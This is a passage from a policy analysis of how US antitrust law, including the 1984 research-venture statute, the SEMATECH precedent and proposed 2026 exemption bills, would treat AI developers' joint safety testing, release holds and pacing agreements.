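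This limits how much the 2004 amendment could help with a coordinated pause. Felstead asks whether an outside auditor that tests every developer's models could count as a standards organisation. It might, if it wrote its tests through an open process and let developers appeal. But the developers that stopped work when the auditor told them to would be participants, so the amendment would not protect their own agreement to stop.

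### What an AI venture could and could not include

Joint testing of AI models easily fits the definition of a research venture. The Act covers the systematic study of phenomena, the testing of engineering techniques, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Congress presumably had physical models in mind. Four developers that wrote a common test of whether their models help with biological weapons, ran it and compared the results would be doing several of these things. So would developers that studied safeguards together or exchanged reports of vulnerabilities. If they notified the agencies, that work would be exempt from both the per se rule and treble damages.

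The 1984 Act would not protect everything else the developers agreed on. Congress excluded exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably requires them. If the developers' staff began comparing launch dates at a meeting about test design, the Act would not cover that part of the conversation.

A stricter exclusion applies to agreements to hold back a model's release. The Act excludes any agreement that restricts a member's marketing, distribution or provision of any product, with narrow exceptions for the venture's own output and intellectual property. This exclusion makes no allowance for restrictions that the venture reasonably requires. Even a promise to keep a model off the market until the joint tests were finished would therefore fall outside the Act, although the developers could still defend it as an ancillary restraint.

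The Act would not protect a pacing agreement either. It excludes agreements that limit a member's other research and development, unless they are reasonably necessary to stop someone from misappropriating what the members contribute or discover. A promise not to train larger models for six months would not meet that exception, because it does not protect trade secrets. The Act would cover only part of an agreement on a safety threshold. Developers could study together where the dangerous level of capability lies, but the Act would not protect a promise not to sell models above it.

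These exclusions don't make an agreement illegal, but they remove the Act's protection, so the developers could face treble damages and perhaps the per se rule. Holland & Knight therefore describe the protection that existing statutes offer for pacing as partial.

### The SEMATECH consortium

The most prominent consortium formed after the Act was SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the decline of American chipmakers might threaten national security. SEMATECH was incorporated that August, and by 1988 it had fourteen members: AT&T, Advanced Micro Devices, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget.

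The members paid the rest. Each owed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, as Irwin and Klenow (1996) explain in *High-tech R&D subsidies*. A company with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2 per cent, and one with $3 billion paid 0.5 per cent. Smaller companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford to join. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for periods of six to thirty months. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and its members were free to do other research of their own.

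Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese chipmaker with operations in the United States, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi and Flamm and Wang as NEC. Some of the benefits still reached foreign companies, because members could form joint ventures with foreign partners and equipment makers could sell to foreign customers.

SEMATECH's by-laws initially barred manufacturers that had developed equipment with its help from selling that equipment to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and the consortium suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy first, which could still put them six to nine months ahead of non-members.

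In its early years SEMATECH bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it on its own production lines and shared what it learned with members. Around 1990 it began to spend more on helping American equipment makers improve their products. It spent less than $30 million on projects with them in 1989 and about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. Its purchases of equipment for its own lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80 per cent of the research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

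SEMATECH lost some members over the change of direction. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992 and Harris a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had drifted from developing processes for advanced chips toward giving cash to equipment companies.

SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its federal subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996. By then it had also begun to admit foreign companies, deciding in 1995 to work with them on the industry's move to larger silicon wafers, 300 millimetres across. According to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, SEMATECH announced a subsidiary, International SEMATECH, in April 1998 and merged with it in January 2000. Flamm and Wang counted eight American and five foreign members in the combined organisation.

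### What the evaluations found

Executives at member companies generally thought SEMATECH was worth the money. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. But the government paid half of the consortium's research budget, which gave the companies a reason to praise the results.

Irwin and Klenow looked for harder evidence in company accounts. They asked whether SEMATECH had committed its members to research they would otherwise have neglected, or had mainly spared them from repeating one another's work. The first effect would have raised members' total research spending, and the second would have lowered it. They compared members with other American semiconductor companies, using 689 annual observations of 71 companies between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each company's usual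 level of research spending, its age and the industry's ups and downs. Only six of the fourteen members appeared in the sample.

They estimated that membership had reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 per cent of sales. They applied a figure of 1.4 per cent to 1991, when the members in their sample had sales of $20.7 billion, and got a reduction of about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the research spending of all the companies in the sample. They concluded that the members had mostly been avoiding duplication. In their view this was efficient but weakened the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing research have reason enough to share it without one. They learned much less about investment and productivity.

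When Flamm and Wang reworked the data, they found serious mistakes. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They had also misplaced the decimal point in one of the affected estimates, so a reported reduction of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. An estimate that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a reduction of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

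Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. The weighted estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but the results changed so much with the sample and method that Flamm and Wang had little confidence in them. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They also rejected the inference about the subsidy, partly because shared research can make new private research worthwhile. Two companies that need the same expensive preliminary work might both abandon their projects if each had to pay for it alone, but go ahead if they could split the cost.

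Flamm and Wang summarise two other studies of returns. Link, Teece and Finan calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993, but did not estimate the return to the country as a whole. Horrigan examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. The announcements considerably raised the value of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on the value of specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to gain too, which suggests that outsiders benefited from research they had not paid for.

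The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful may be that its remaining members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. They had no need to flatter the government by then, so they probably found the work valuable. But this is evidence only of the benefit to members, not of the benefit to the public or the effect on Japanese competitors.

### Why American chipmakers recovered

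American chipmakers regained world market share after the mid-1980s, and people sometimes give SEMATECH part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow list several other causes that could account for most of the recovery. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition. Demand also shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors, which helped companies such as Intel.

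The timing also makes it hard to credit SEMATECH with the start of the industry's recovery. Profits across the American industry began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had barely begun work and few of its results could have reached a factory. It may have contributed later, but none of these studies measured its effect on market share. SEMATECH is therefore a reasonable precedent for rivals running a useful laboratory together, but it gives poor support to the claim that relaxing antitrust law defeats a foreign competitor.

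### Cooperation to go faster and cooperation to go slower

Congress passed the 1984 Act partly out of fear of Japan, to help American companies advance faster than they could separately. Pacing would instead slow them down, and the main reason to oppose it is fear of China. A legislator worried about foreign competition could therefore consistently support the 1984 Act and reject an exemption for pacing.

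The two kinds of cooperation also give companies opposite incentives. A company that left SEMATECH lost access to its research, but a company that leaves a pacing agreement can immediately use the capability it was holding back. Because membership was valuable, SEMATECH could exclude a Japanese company that wanted to join. The signatories of a pacing agreement would want Chinese developers to join, but those developers might do better by staying out.

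Still, the economic arguments for joint research and for pacing both start from the effects of a company's research on others. The case for joint research is that companies acting alone do too little because some of the benefit goes to others, and the case for pacing is that they go too fast because some of the danger falls on others. Economists accept in principle that companies can go too fast. Flamm and Wang note, for instance, that companies racing to be first to a patent can spend more on research than is good for society.

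But companies can also profit from a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. In the standard economic models that Flamm and Wang review, competitors that coordinate their research budgets to maximise their joint profits sometimes do less research. This happens when little of what one company learns helps the others, so its research mainly takes business from them. Because companies could agree to the same delay out of greed or caution, Congress had good reason to leave such agreements out of the 1984 Act. Anyone who wants an exemption for pacing has to explain how the government would tell the two motives apart.

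The argument of 1984 still supports the lighter terms of an AI safety agreement. Research into safeguards has large spillovers, because a method that prevents a disaster also benefits companies that did not pay for it. Developers acting alone will therefore probably do too little of it. Sharing the work could also save them time. Suppose four developers each spend eight weeks writing and running their own safety tests, and a common set of tests cuts this to six. Each can then release its model two weeks earlier, and foreign competitors have gained nothing from the agreement. The drawback, for anyone worried about the pace of AI, is that the developers may use the time saved to make their models more capable.

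The argument that the 1984 law and SEMATECH would make American firms more competitive supports a safety threshold only where the threshold does the same for the signatories, for instance by persuading cautious customers to trust their models. A threshold that keeps a finished model off the market has to be justified by the danger it avoids. A fixed release hold or a slower pace of development always has to be justified that way, and the history of SEMATECH cannot help to do so.

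Developers might jointly agree to release a new model to trusted partners first, to keep Chinese companies from training on its outputs. Like SEMATECH's rule that equipment makers had to wait a year before selling to non-members, this agreement would be meant to keep a new technology from outsiders for a while. It would serve Congress's 1984 purpose of strengthening American companies against a foreign rival. But the Act as written would not protect the developers, because they would be restricting the distribution of their own products.

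## The exemptions and guidance proposed for AI developers

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. The bill would create an antitrust exemption, meaning that the conduct it specifies would not violate the antitrust laws. It would protect the staged release that the 1984 Act leaves exposed to antitrust liability. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House the same day, with cosponsors from both parties.

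The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) says the bill would help American AI companies defend against "espionage by Communist China". *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a summary of the bill, cites Anthropic's discovery that Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. But the bill would also let competitors agree to delay releases or slow down training, which goes well beyond preventing distillation.

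### What counts as a risk

The exemption would apply only to work on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill lists six:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponizes, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
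3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is open to theft, distillation or tampering that creates such a risk or that benefits one of the four countries.

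The bill's list of risks omits many common worries about AI. It would not cover agreements among developers to restrict chatbots for teenagers, or to protect jobs by releasing models more slowly. Rapid progress isn't a covered risk in itself either. However, Amodei gives two reasons for pacing, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors, and these fit the fourth and fifth risks fairly well.

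### Sharing information and agreeing to delay

The bill exempts two kinds of conduct. The first is exchanging information or assistance relating to a covered risk, which companies could do in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its engineers for a round of tests. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, if Google learned from OpenAI how attackers were getting past a safeguard, it could repair its own models but would have to keep the details from staff who might use them to improve a product. This part of the exemption does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

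The second part applies to agreements to reduce covered risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. This wording is broad enough to include agreements to set a safety threshold, hold back a release or pace development. Before the delay begins, the companies must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The ban on boycotts and market division does not apply to this part, presumably because an agreement not to supply certain customers could look like a boycott. Developers could therefore agree to offer a new model only to trusted partners at first, if their purpose was to stop a Chinese laboratory from distilling it.

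The "exclusive purpose" test is less strict than it sounds. The bill allows an action to have other purposes if they account for only an insubstantial part of it. The test also concerns what the companies intend, so a delay that happened to save them money could still qualify. But most delays would be commercially useful to somebody, if only by letting a company keep selling an older model, and a plaintiff would search executives' emails for signs that they wanted that benefit.

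The three hypothetical agreements discussed earlier would have different results under this test. A common set of tests for help with biological weapons falls easily within the first part. A safety threshold based on those tests is clearly linked to the risk and falls within the second part once the developers give notice. The six-month hold on every model, whatever the tests show, is harder to defend. Its signatories would have to explain why they were holding back models that had passed, so they would find it difficult to prove that almost their whole purpose was to reduce a specific risk.

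### Proof, secrecy and damages

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company that relied on it would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the required purpose. This requirement addresses the problem that companies might agree to the same delay out of either greed or caution. Because the exemption would only be a defence, the plaintiffs in a case like *Buist* could still sue and demand documents, and a judge might not decide whether it applied until the companies had handed over years of correspondence.

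A company that failed to prove its purpose would face ordinary antitrust liability, including treble damages. The bill does not limit damages as the 1984 Act does, so cautious developers would probably want to use both laws, filing notice of their joint research under the 1984 Act and relying on the new exemption for any delay.

The bill would also protect companies against claims under state law. Its definition of the antitrust laws, borrowed from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The bill adds a sentence that treats state laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". This addition seems intended to stop plaintiffs from avoiding the exemption by suing under state law, though a plaintiff could argue that a stricter state law does conflict.

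The Schiff–Banks bill would require the Justice Department to keep notices of delay secret. Under the 1984 Act, an agency publishes a short notice of each venture. The bill instead exempts notices from freedom-of-information requests and forbids their use for anything except a suit to stop the conduct. Secrecy would help keep foreign rivals from learning how long American models will be delayed, but it would also keep that information from customers and excluded companies, who are the most likely to notice if a safety agreement was protecting profits. The rule also seems badly drafted. Read literally, it might prevent a company sued by its customers from using its own notice to show that it had given one, although a court would probably avoid that result.

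### How the government could raise the objection in court

The bill also addresses foreign rivalry through the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction, a court order that would stop the conduct. The companies would lose their exemption from such an order if they failed to prove good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase in covered artificial intelligence security risks".

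Since a foreign adversary's development of AI can be a covered risk, the government could use this clause to argue that an agreement helps China. Suppose four American developers stop training larger models for six months because they fear losing control of systems that improve themselves. They give notice, and the Justice Department sues. It must first show that the agreement violates antitrust law, which should not be difficult because the companies promised to restrict output. The companies then prove that they acted in good faith. The government replies that a laboratory directed by the Chinese state will use the six months to build systems that threaten national security, and that this danger outweighs the one the pause reduces. If the court agrees, it can order the companies to end the pause even though they acted in good faith.

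This comes close to turning the foreign free-rider objection into a rule of law. The government would have to show both conversion (that outsiders turn the delay into capability) and balance (that the resulting danger exceeds the safety gained). Proving commercial free-riding alone would not be enough, because an American company's lost revenue is not a covered risk. Evidence that customers had moved to Chinese models would matter only if it helped to show that a dangerous capability was advancing.

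The bill's definitions would make the government's case harder still. The government would need evidence that Beijing owned, controlled or directed the laboratory in question, because a company does not meet the definition just by being Chinese. It would also have to show that the laboratory's work posed a significant threat and that the agreement made the threat worse. The developers could answer that a laboratory that learns from American models would slow down when they did.

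The bill gives no method for comparing different kinds of risk. A pause might, for example, lower the chance of losing control of an American system by one percentage point and raise the chance of a dangerous Chinese military system by two. Total expected harm would then increase only if the second disaster were more than half as bad as the first. Nobody has reliable figures for such a comparison. The government might rely on classified intelligence, and judges often defer to officials on national security. This could help an administration that already believed any slowdown would benefit China, but it would still have to persuade a court about a particular agreement.

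Another possible purpose of the clause is to block agreements that could make AI more dangerous by reducing testing. The bill would let companies agree to limit testing and evaluation as well as training. But the clause covers any overall increase in the listed risks, and the first risk on the list is about foreign adversaries.

Only the Attorney General could use the clause, and only to obtain an injunction. Customers suing for damages could not defeat the exemption by proving that China had gained, and companies that had proved their good faith would not owe damages just because the government later showed that their agreement was a mistake. The same definition also helps the developers, who could cite the risk of foreign distillation as their reason for holding back a model, so both sides in a case might claim to be protecting the country from China.

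### Latta's earlier amendment

Latta had proposed a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require companies planning a delay to notify both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. Either could then go to court to stop the conduct. The July bill removes the commission from both roles.

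The June amendment also gives the government more power over the exemption than the July bill does. The companies lose it if either agency "determines" that they are not acting in good faith or are "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, a court has to find much the same thing, and the clause about overall risk affects only injunctions. A determination under the June text would remove the whole antitrust exemption, which would seem to open the companies to damages. Andrew Ferguson, who runs the commission, doubts the companies' sincerity, so few general counsels would feel safe relying on the exemption.

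The amendment also lists foreign development as a covered risk, although fifth instead of first. But it has no clause about an overall increase in risk. An official who thought an agreement was helping China would have to call the agreement an unreasonable anticompetitive act, and a foreign rival's gain in capability doesn't fit that description well.

The June amendment may not protect an agreement to delay. It exempts exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying AI, whereas the July bill exempts companies that "coordinate or enter into agreements". A plaintiff could argue that the amendment lets competitors discuss a pause but not promise to carry it out. Since the amendment requires notice of a "coordinated delay", Latta probably meant to cover agreements as well as discussions, and the July wording removes the doubt.

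### What became of the exemption

Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to the defense authorization bill because Congress passes one every year. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Latta introduced his separate bill the next day, which suggests that he could not count on an exemption in the defense bill. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier, mainly because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending.

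*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The past tense suggests that they had lost it by then. The separate bills made little visible progress. In late August, FastDemocracy's page on the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) still listed the referral to the House Judiciary Committee as the last action on Latta's bill.

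In early December negotiators had almost finished the compromise between the House and Senate versions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they might release the text within days. One of the three bills is Banks's. Eastland does not mention an antitrust exemption. At that point the exemption had not become law, and there was no public sign that it was in the final package.

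If the package leaves the bill out and Congress does not pass it separately before the session ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. The new Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that a new House caucus on AI safety already has more than two dozen members. Two of the caucus's three leaders, George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, cosponsored Latta's bill. Opposition to an exemption extends beyond the White House. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

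### The cybersecurity model

The Schiff–Banks bill takes much of its language from the *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. That law lets companies share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, as well as defensive measures and help in responding, without violating the antitrust laws. The agencies had already said in 2014 that they were unlikely to object to this kind of sharing, so Congress was mostly making that assurance into law, which also binds private plaintiffs.

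AI developers can use the 2015 law when someone attacks their computer systems. It applies less clearly to a distillation campaign, because the attackers may only open accounts and ask questions. It applies even less clearly when a developer wants to warn rivals that its own unreleased model can help design a pathogen, because nobody has attacked anything. The law contains no exemption for agreements to delay a product.

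The AI bill is in one respect more permissive about sharing information than the 2015 law on which it is modeled. The 2015 law says that it does not permit exchanges of customer lists or of "information regarding future competitive planning". The AI bill repeats the law's other bans, including those on price fixing and boycotts, but omits these two. There is a good reason for the change, since developers can hardly avoid revealing their plans when they discuss a dangerous unreleased model, but it also removes a protection against the kind of conversation that worries antitrust lawyers most.

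The 2015 law also shows how unreliable a temporary exemption can be. It expired in September 2025, and a budget deal the following February renewed it only until September 30, 2026, according to *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on November 2 that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035. The AI bill has no expiry date, so developers would avoid this uncertainty, but Congress would have no fixed occasion to ask whether the exemption had been useful.

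### Letters and guidelines from the agencies

Developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without new legislation. They describe what they propose to do, and the antitrust division says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The division keeps the right to change its mind, but by its own account it has never brought a criminal prosecution after giving a favourable answer to a full and truthful request. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions.

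The division has issued these letters for security work before. In 2000 it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies. In April 2020 it used a faster procedure to clear five medical distributors to work with federal agencies on supplies of masks and other protective equipment. Four AI developers with a plan for joint testing could reasonably expect a favourable letter, especially since the head of the division has invited them to bring him their concerns.

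A request for a six-month hold would be much less promising, because the companies would be asking the division to approve a restriction on output. A refusal would be awkward evidence against them in a later lawsuit, and even a favourable letter would not bind customers or state attorneys general. The division also normally publishes requests and its answers, so companies cannot count on keeping the details secret.

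General guidelines would save companies from asking about each project. The agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, over the dissent of Ferguson and another commissioner. Under the old safe harbors, the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. They would ordinarily not challenge its effect on competition in research if at least three independent outsiders had the means and incentive to pursue closely similar work.

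An agreement among the leading American developers would almost certainly exceed the 20 per cent limit, but it might have satisfied the research test if DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI counted as the three outsiders. The safe harbors would have given little help with a bare promise to slow down, because they did not cover agreements that courts condemn per se.

In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines. The spillover argument ICLE made to them that year supports more lenient treatment of joint safety research, but not of a delay. In new guidelines, the agencies could usefully state that developers may run common tests, exchange reports of dangerous capabilities and publish shared methods. They could also explain when they would treat a delay as a reasonable part of joint testing. They could not promise that a court would agree. According to Law360, AI companies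 have asked both regulators and Congress for a broad exemption, but regulators can decide only which cases they will bring themselves.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The *Defense Production Act of 1950*, which is already law, gives the President another route. If he finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense, he or an official he appoints can ask companies to make a voluntary agreement under section 708. Companies that act within the agreement have a defense against antitrust suits, including private ones, unless they intended to violate the antitrust laws. They have to prove that the defense applies, as in the Schiff–Banks bill.

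The government supervises these agreements closely. Before one takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic.

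The section 708 route would suit joint testing for biological or cyber weapons, where the link to national defense is easy to show. It might also support a threshold or a short delay. But governments have used section 708 mainly to get supplies to where they were needed, and a court might question its new use for an agreement to postpone a product. The route also depends on the President, and Trump is unlikely to declare that national defense requires American developers to slow down. His signature on the September accord does not give its signatories the legal defense under section 708, which has its own procedure.

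### What each route would cover

The table lists the terms of a safety agreement from the lightest to the most demanding. "Delay" includes release holds and pacing. The last column covers lawsuits by customers or competitors.

| Route | Common testing | Sharing information | Safety threshold | Delay | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff–Banks bill, if enacted | Yes | Yes | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice and a specific risk | Defence, if companies prove their purpose |
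| Latta's amendment, if enacted | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Defence, unless an agency finds bad faith or unreasonable conduct |
| 1984 Act | Yes | Yes, about research | Study of the danger only | No | Actual damages only, after notification |
| 2015 cybersecurity law, while in force | Only in response to a cyber threat | Cyber threats only | No | No | Exempt |
| 2014 agency statement | No | Cyber threats only | No | No | No protection |
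| Business review letter | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Unlikely | No protection |
| New collaboration guidelines | Probably | Probably | Possibly | Only as part of joint testing | No protection |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Yes, if the government approves | Yes, if the government approves | Possibly | Possibly, but untested | Defence, if companies prove it applies |

Developers could begin common testing now under the 1984 Act and seek a business review letter for extra reassurance. The only existing route to an agreed delay is an untested use of the Defense Production Act.

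### What an American exemption cannot cover

The frontier developers sell their models in the European Union and the United Kingdom, so a worldwide release hold would delay products for customers there too. An exemption from Congress would not be a defence in Europe, because it would allow the companies to coordinate but not require them to.

Under Article 101 of the EU treaty, the companies could argue that their agreement deserved an exemption of its own. They would have to show that it improved products or promoted technical progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, and imposed no unnecessary restrictions. The agreement would also have to leave competition in a substantial part of the market, which would be a serious obstacle if every leading American developer had signed. Strong Chinese competition would help the companies on this point, as it would in an American court.

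British law contains a similar prohibition and exemption. It also lets a minister exclude an agreement for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", a power the government used in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies. Britain could therefore match an American exemption fairly quickly. The European Commission can give informal guidance on a new kind of agreement, but this guidance would not bind European courts.

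Developers could try to avoid the problem by leaving Europe out of a release hold, but they would then be selling the allegedly dangerous model to Europeans while Americans waited. This would not work for pacing, because an untrained model is unavailable everywhere. China's competition law also applies to foreign agreements that restrict competition in the Chinese market. China would have a weak case against OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models there, but might have a stronger one against a signatory that does more business in the country.

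## Whether an exemption would protect incumbents, and domestic firms that stay out

Most of the exemption's critics in Washington fear that the largest American developers would use it against smaller American ones. Few object that it would have no force abroad. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said in September that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", The Indian Express reported. He called this his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

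David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has been making the charge for longer. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it frightens officials into writing rules that suit it. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 he was saying Amodei wanted a DMV for AI, a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Clubic reports that when Amodei asked for a waiver the next month, Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and the request a pretext for building a cartel.

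Two Republican senators rejected an exemption at a hearing on September 15. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, mocked AI executives for wanting to "lock in our monopoly status", as Mark (2026) reports in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Josh Hawley said he would never agree to let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the rules for such an important technology cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

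A commercial motive for proposing a slowdown is easy to find. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November essay gives a less cynical reason for wanting to stay in front: a leading company can do more to improve the others' safety practices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the developers' views on safety are "very genuinely held", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable and lack "huge moats". A sincere company can still write rules that happen to protect it from competition, so the terms of an agreement are a better guide to that danger than the companies' motives.

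### How the terms could exclude competitors

If the four leading developers promise not to release models above some safety threshold, a start-up that has not signed can release one anyway and profit from their restraint. The agreement would hurt the start-up only if something else imposed its terms on the start-up, such as a law that copies them, customers who insist on them, or the signatories' control of something the start-up needs. Ferguson is right to worry mainly about an exemption combined with regulation, because an exemption alone would do little to protect incumbents from competition.

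AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House accord shows how the combination could come about. According to the accord, its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". Its signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so a similar law would require little more of them, while a smaller developer would have to build all of this from nothing.

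The cost of evaluation could be large. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. At $200 million a year, such a contract would take 0.4 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 40 per cent at one with $500 million. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a small developer with one model would need much less evaluation. But some of the work, such as testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, costs about the same regardless of how many customers the model has.

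Incumbents could also design the tests around their own products. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a developer that helps set a threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model passes it. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". This happened in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code, and he helped arrange an official letter implying that Hydrolevel's design was unsafe. His company's salesmen then used the letter to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable.

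A standard can exclude competitors without any such trick. Senator John Kennedy planned to propose in September that developers must be able to shut down their systems, according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic could comply because they serve their main models from computers they own or rent, but a company that publishes an open-weight model could not, because other people run their own copies. The rule might still be a good one, since a dangerous model is worse if nobody can switch it off. But it would remove many cheap competitors from the market, including some whose models are harmless, unless it applied only above a high level of capability.

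### Project Glasswing

A group of companies can also exclude others by refusing to share. Anthropic runs a consortium, Project Glasswing, that uses its Mythos model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members exchange sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has described as far more capable than any publicly available system. In April an article in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication at the University of Chicago, argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It added that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models, according to AI Central.

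Anthropic has a plausible reason to be selective. A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them, and releasing it to everyone at once would give defenders no head start. The legal case against the consortium also looks weak if Anthropic alone decides who gets in, because a company may generally choose its own customers. Its contracts with members are agreements between a supplier and its users, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

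The case would be stronger if the members helped to keep others out. The Associated Press, a news agency owned jointly by newspapers, had by-laws that barred members from passing its news to outsiders and let them obstruct the admission of their own competitors. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that these by-laws violated the Sherman Act. A Glasswing member with a veto over a competitor's application would be in much the same position. Glasswing may therefore threaten its members' competitors more than it threatens other AI developers. For instance, a small security company without access might have to bid for contracts against a member that finds flaws much faster.

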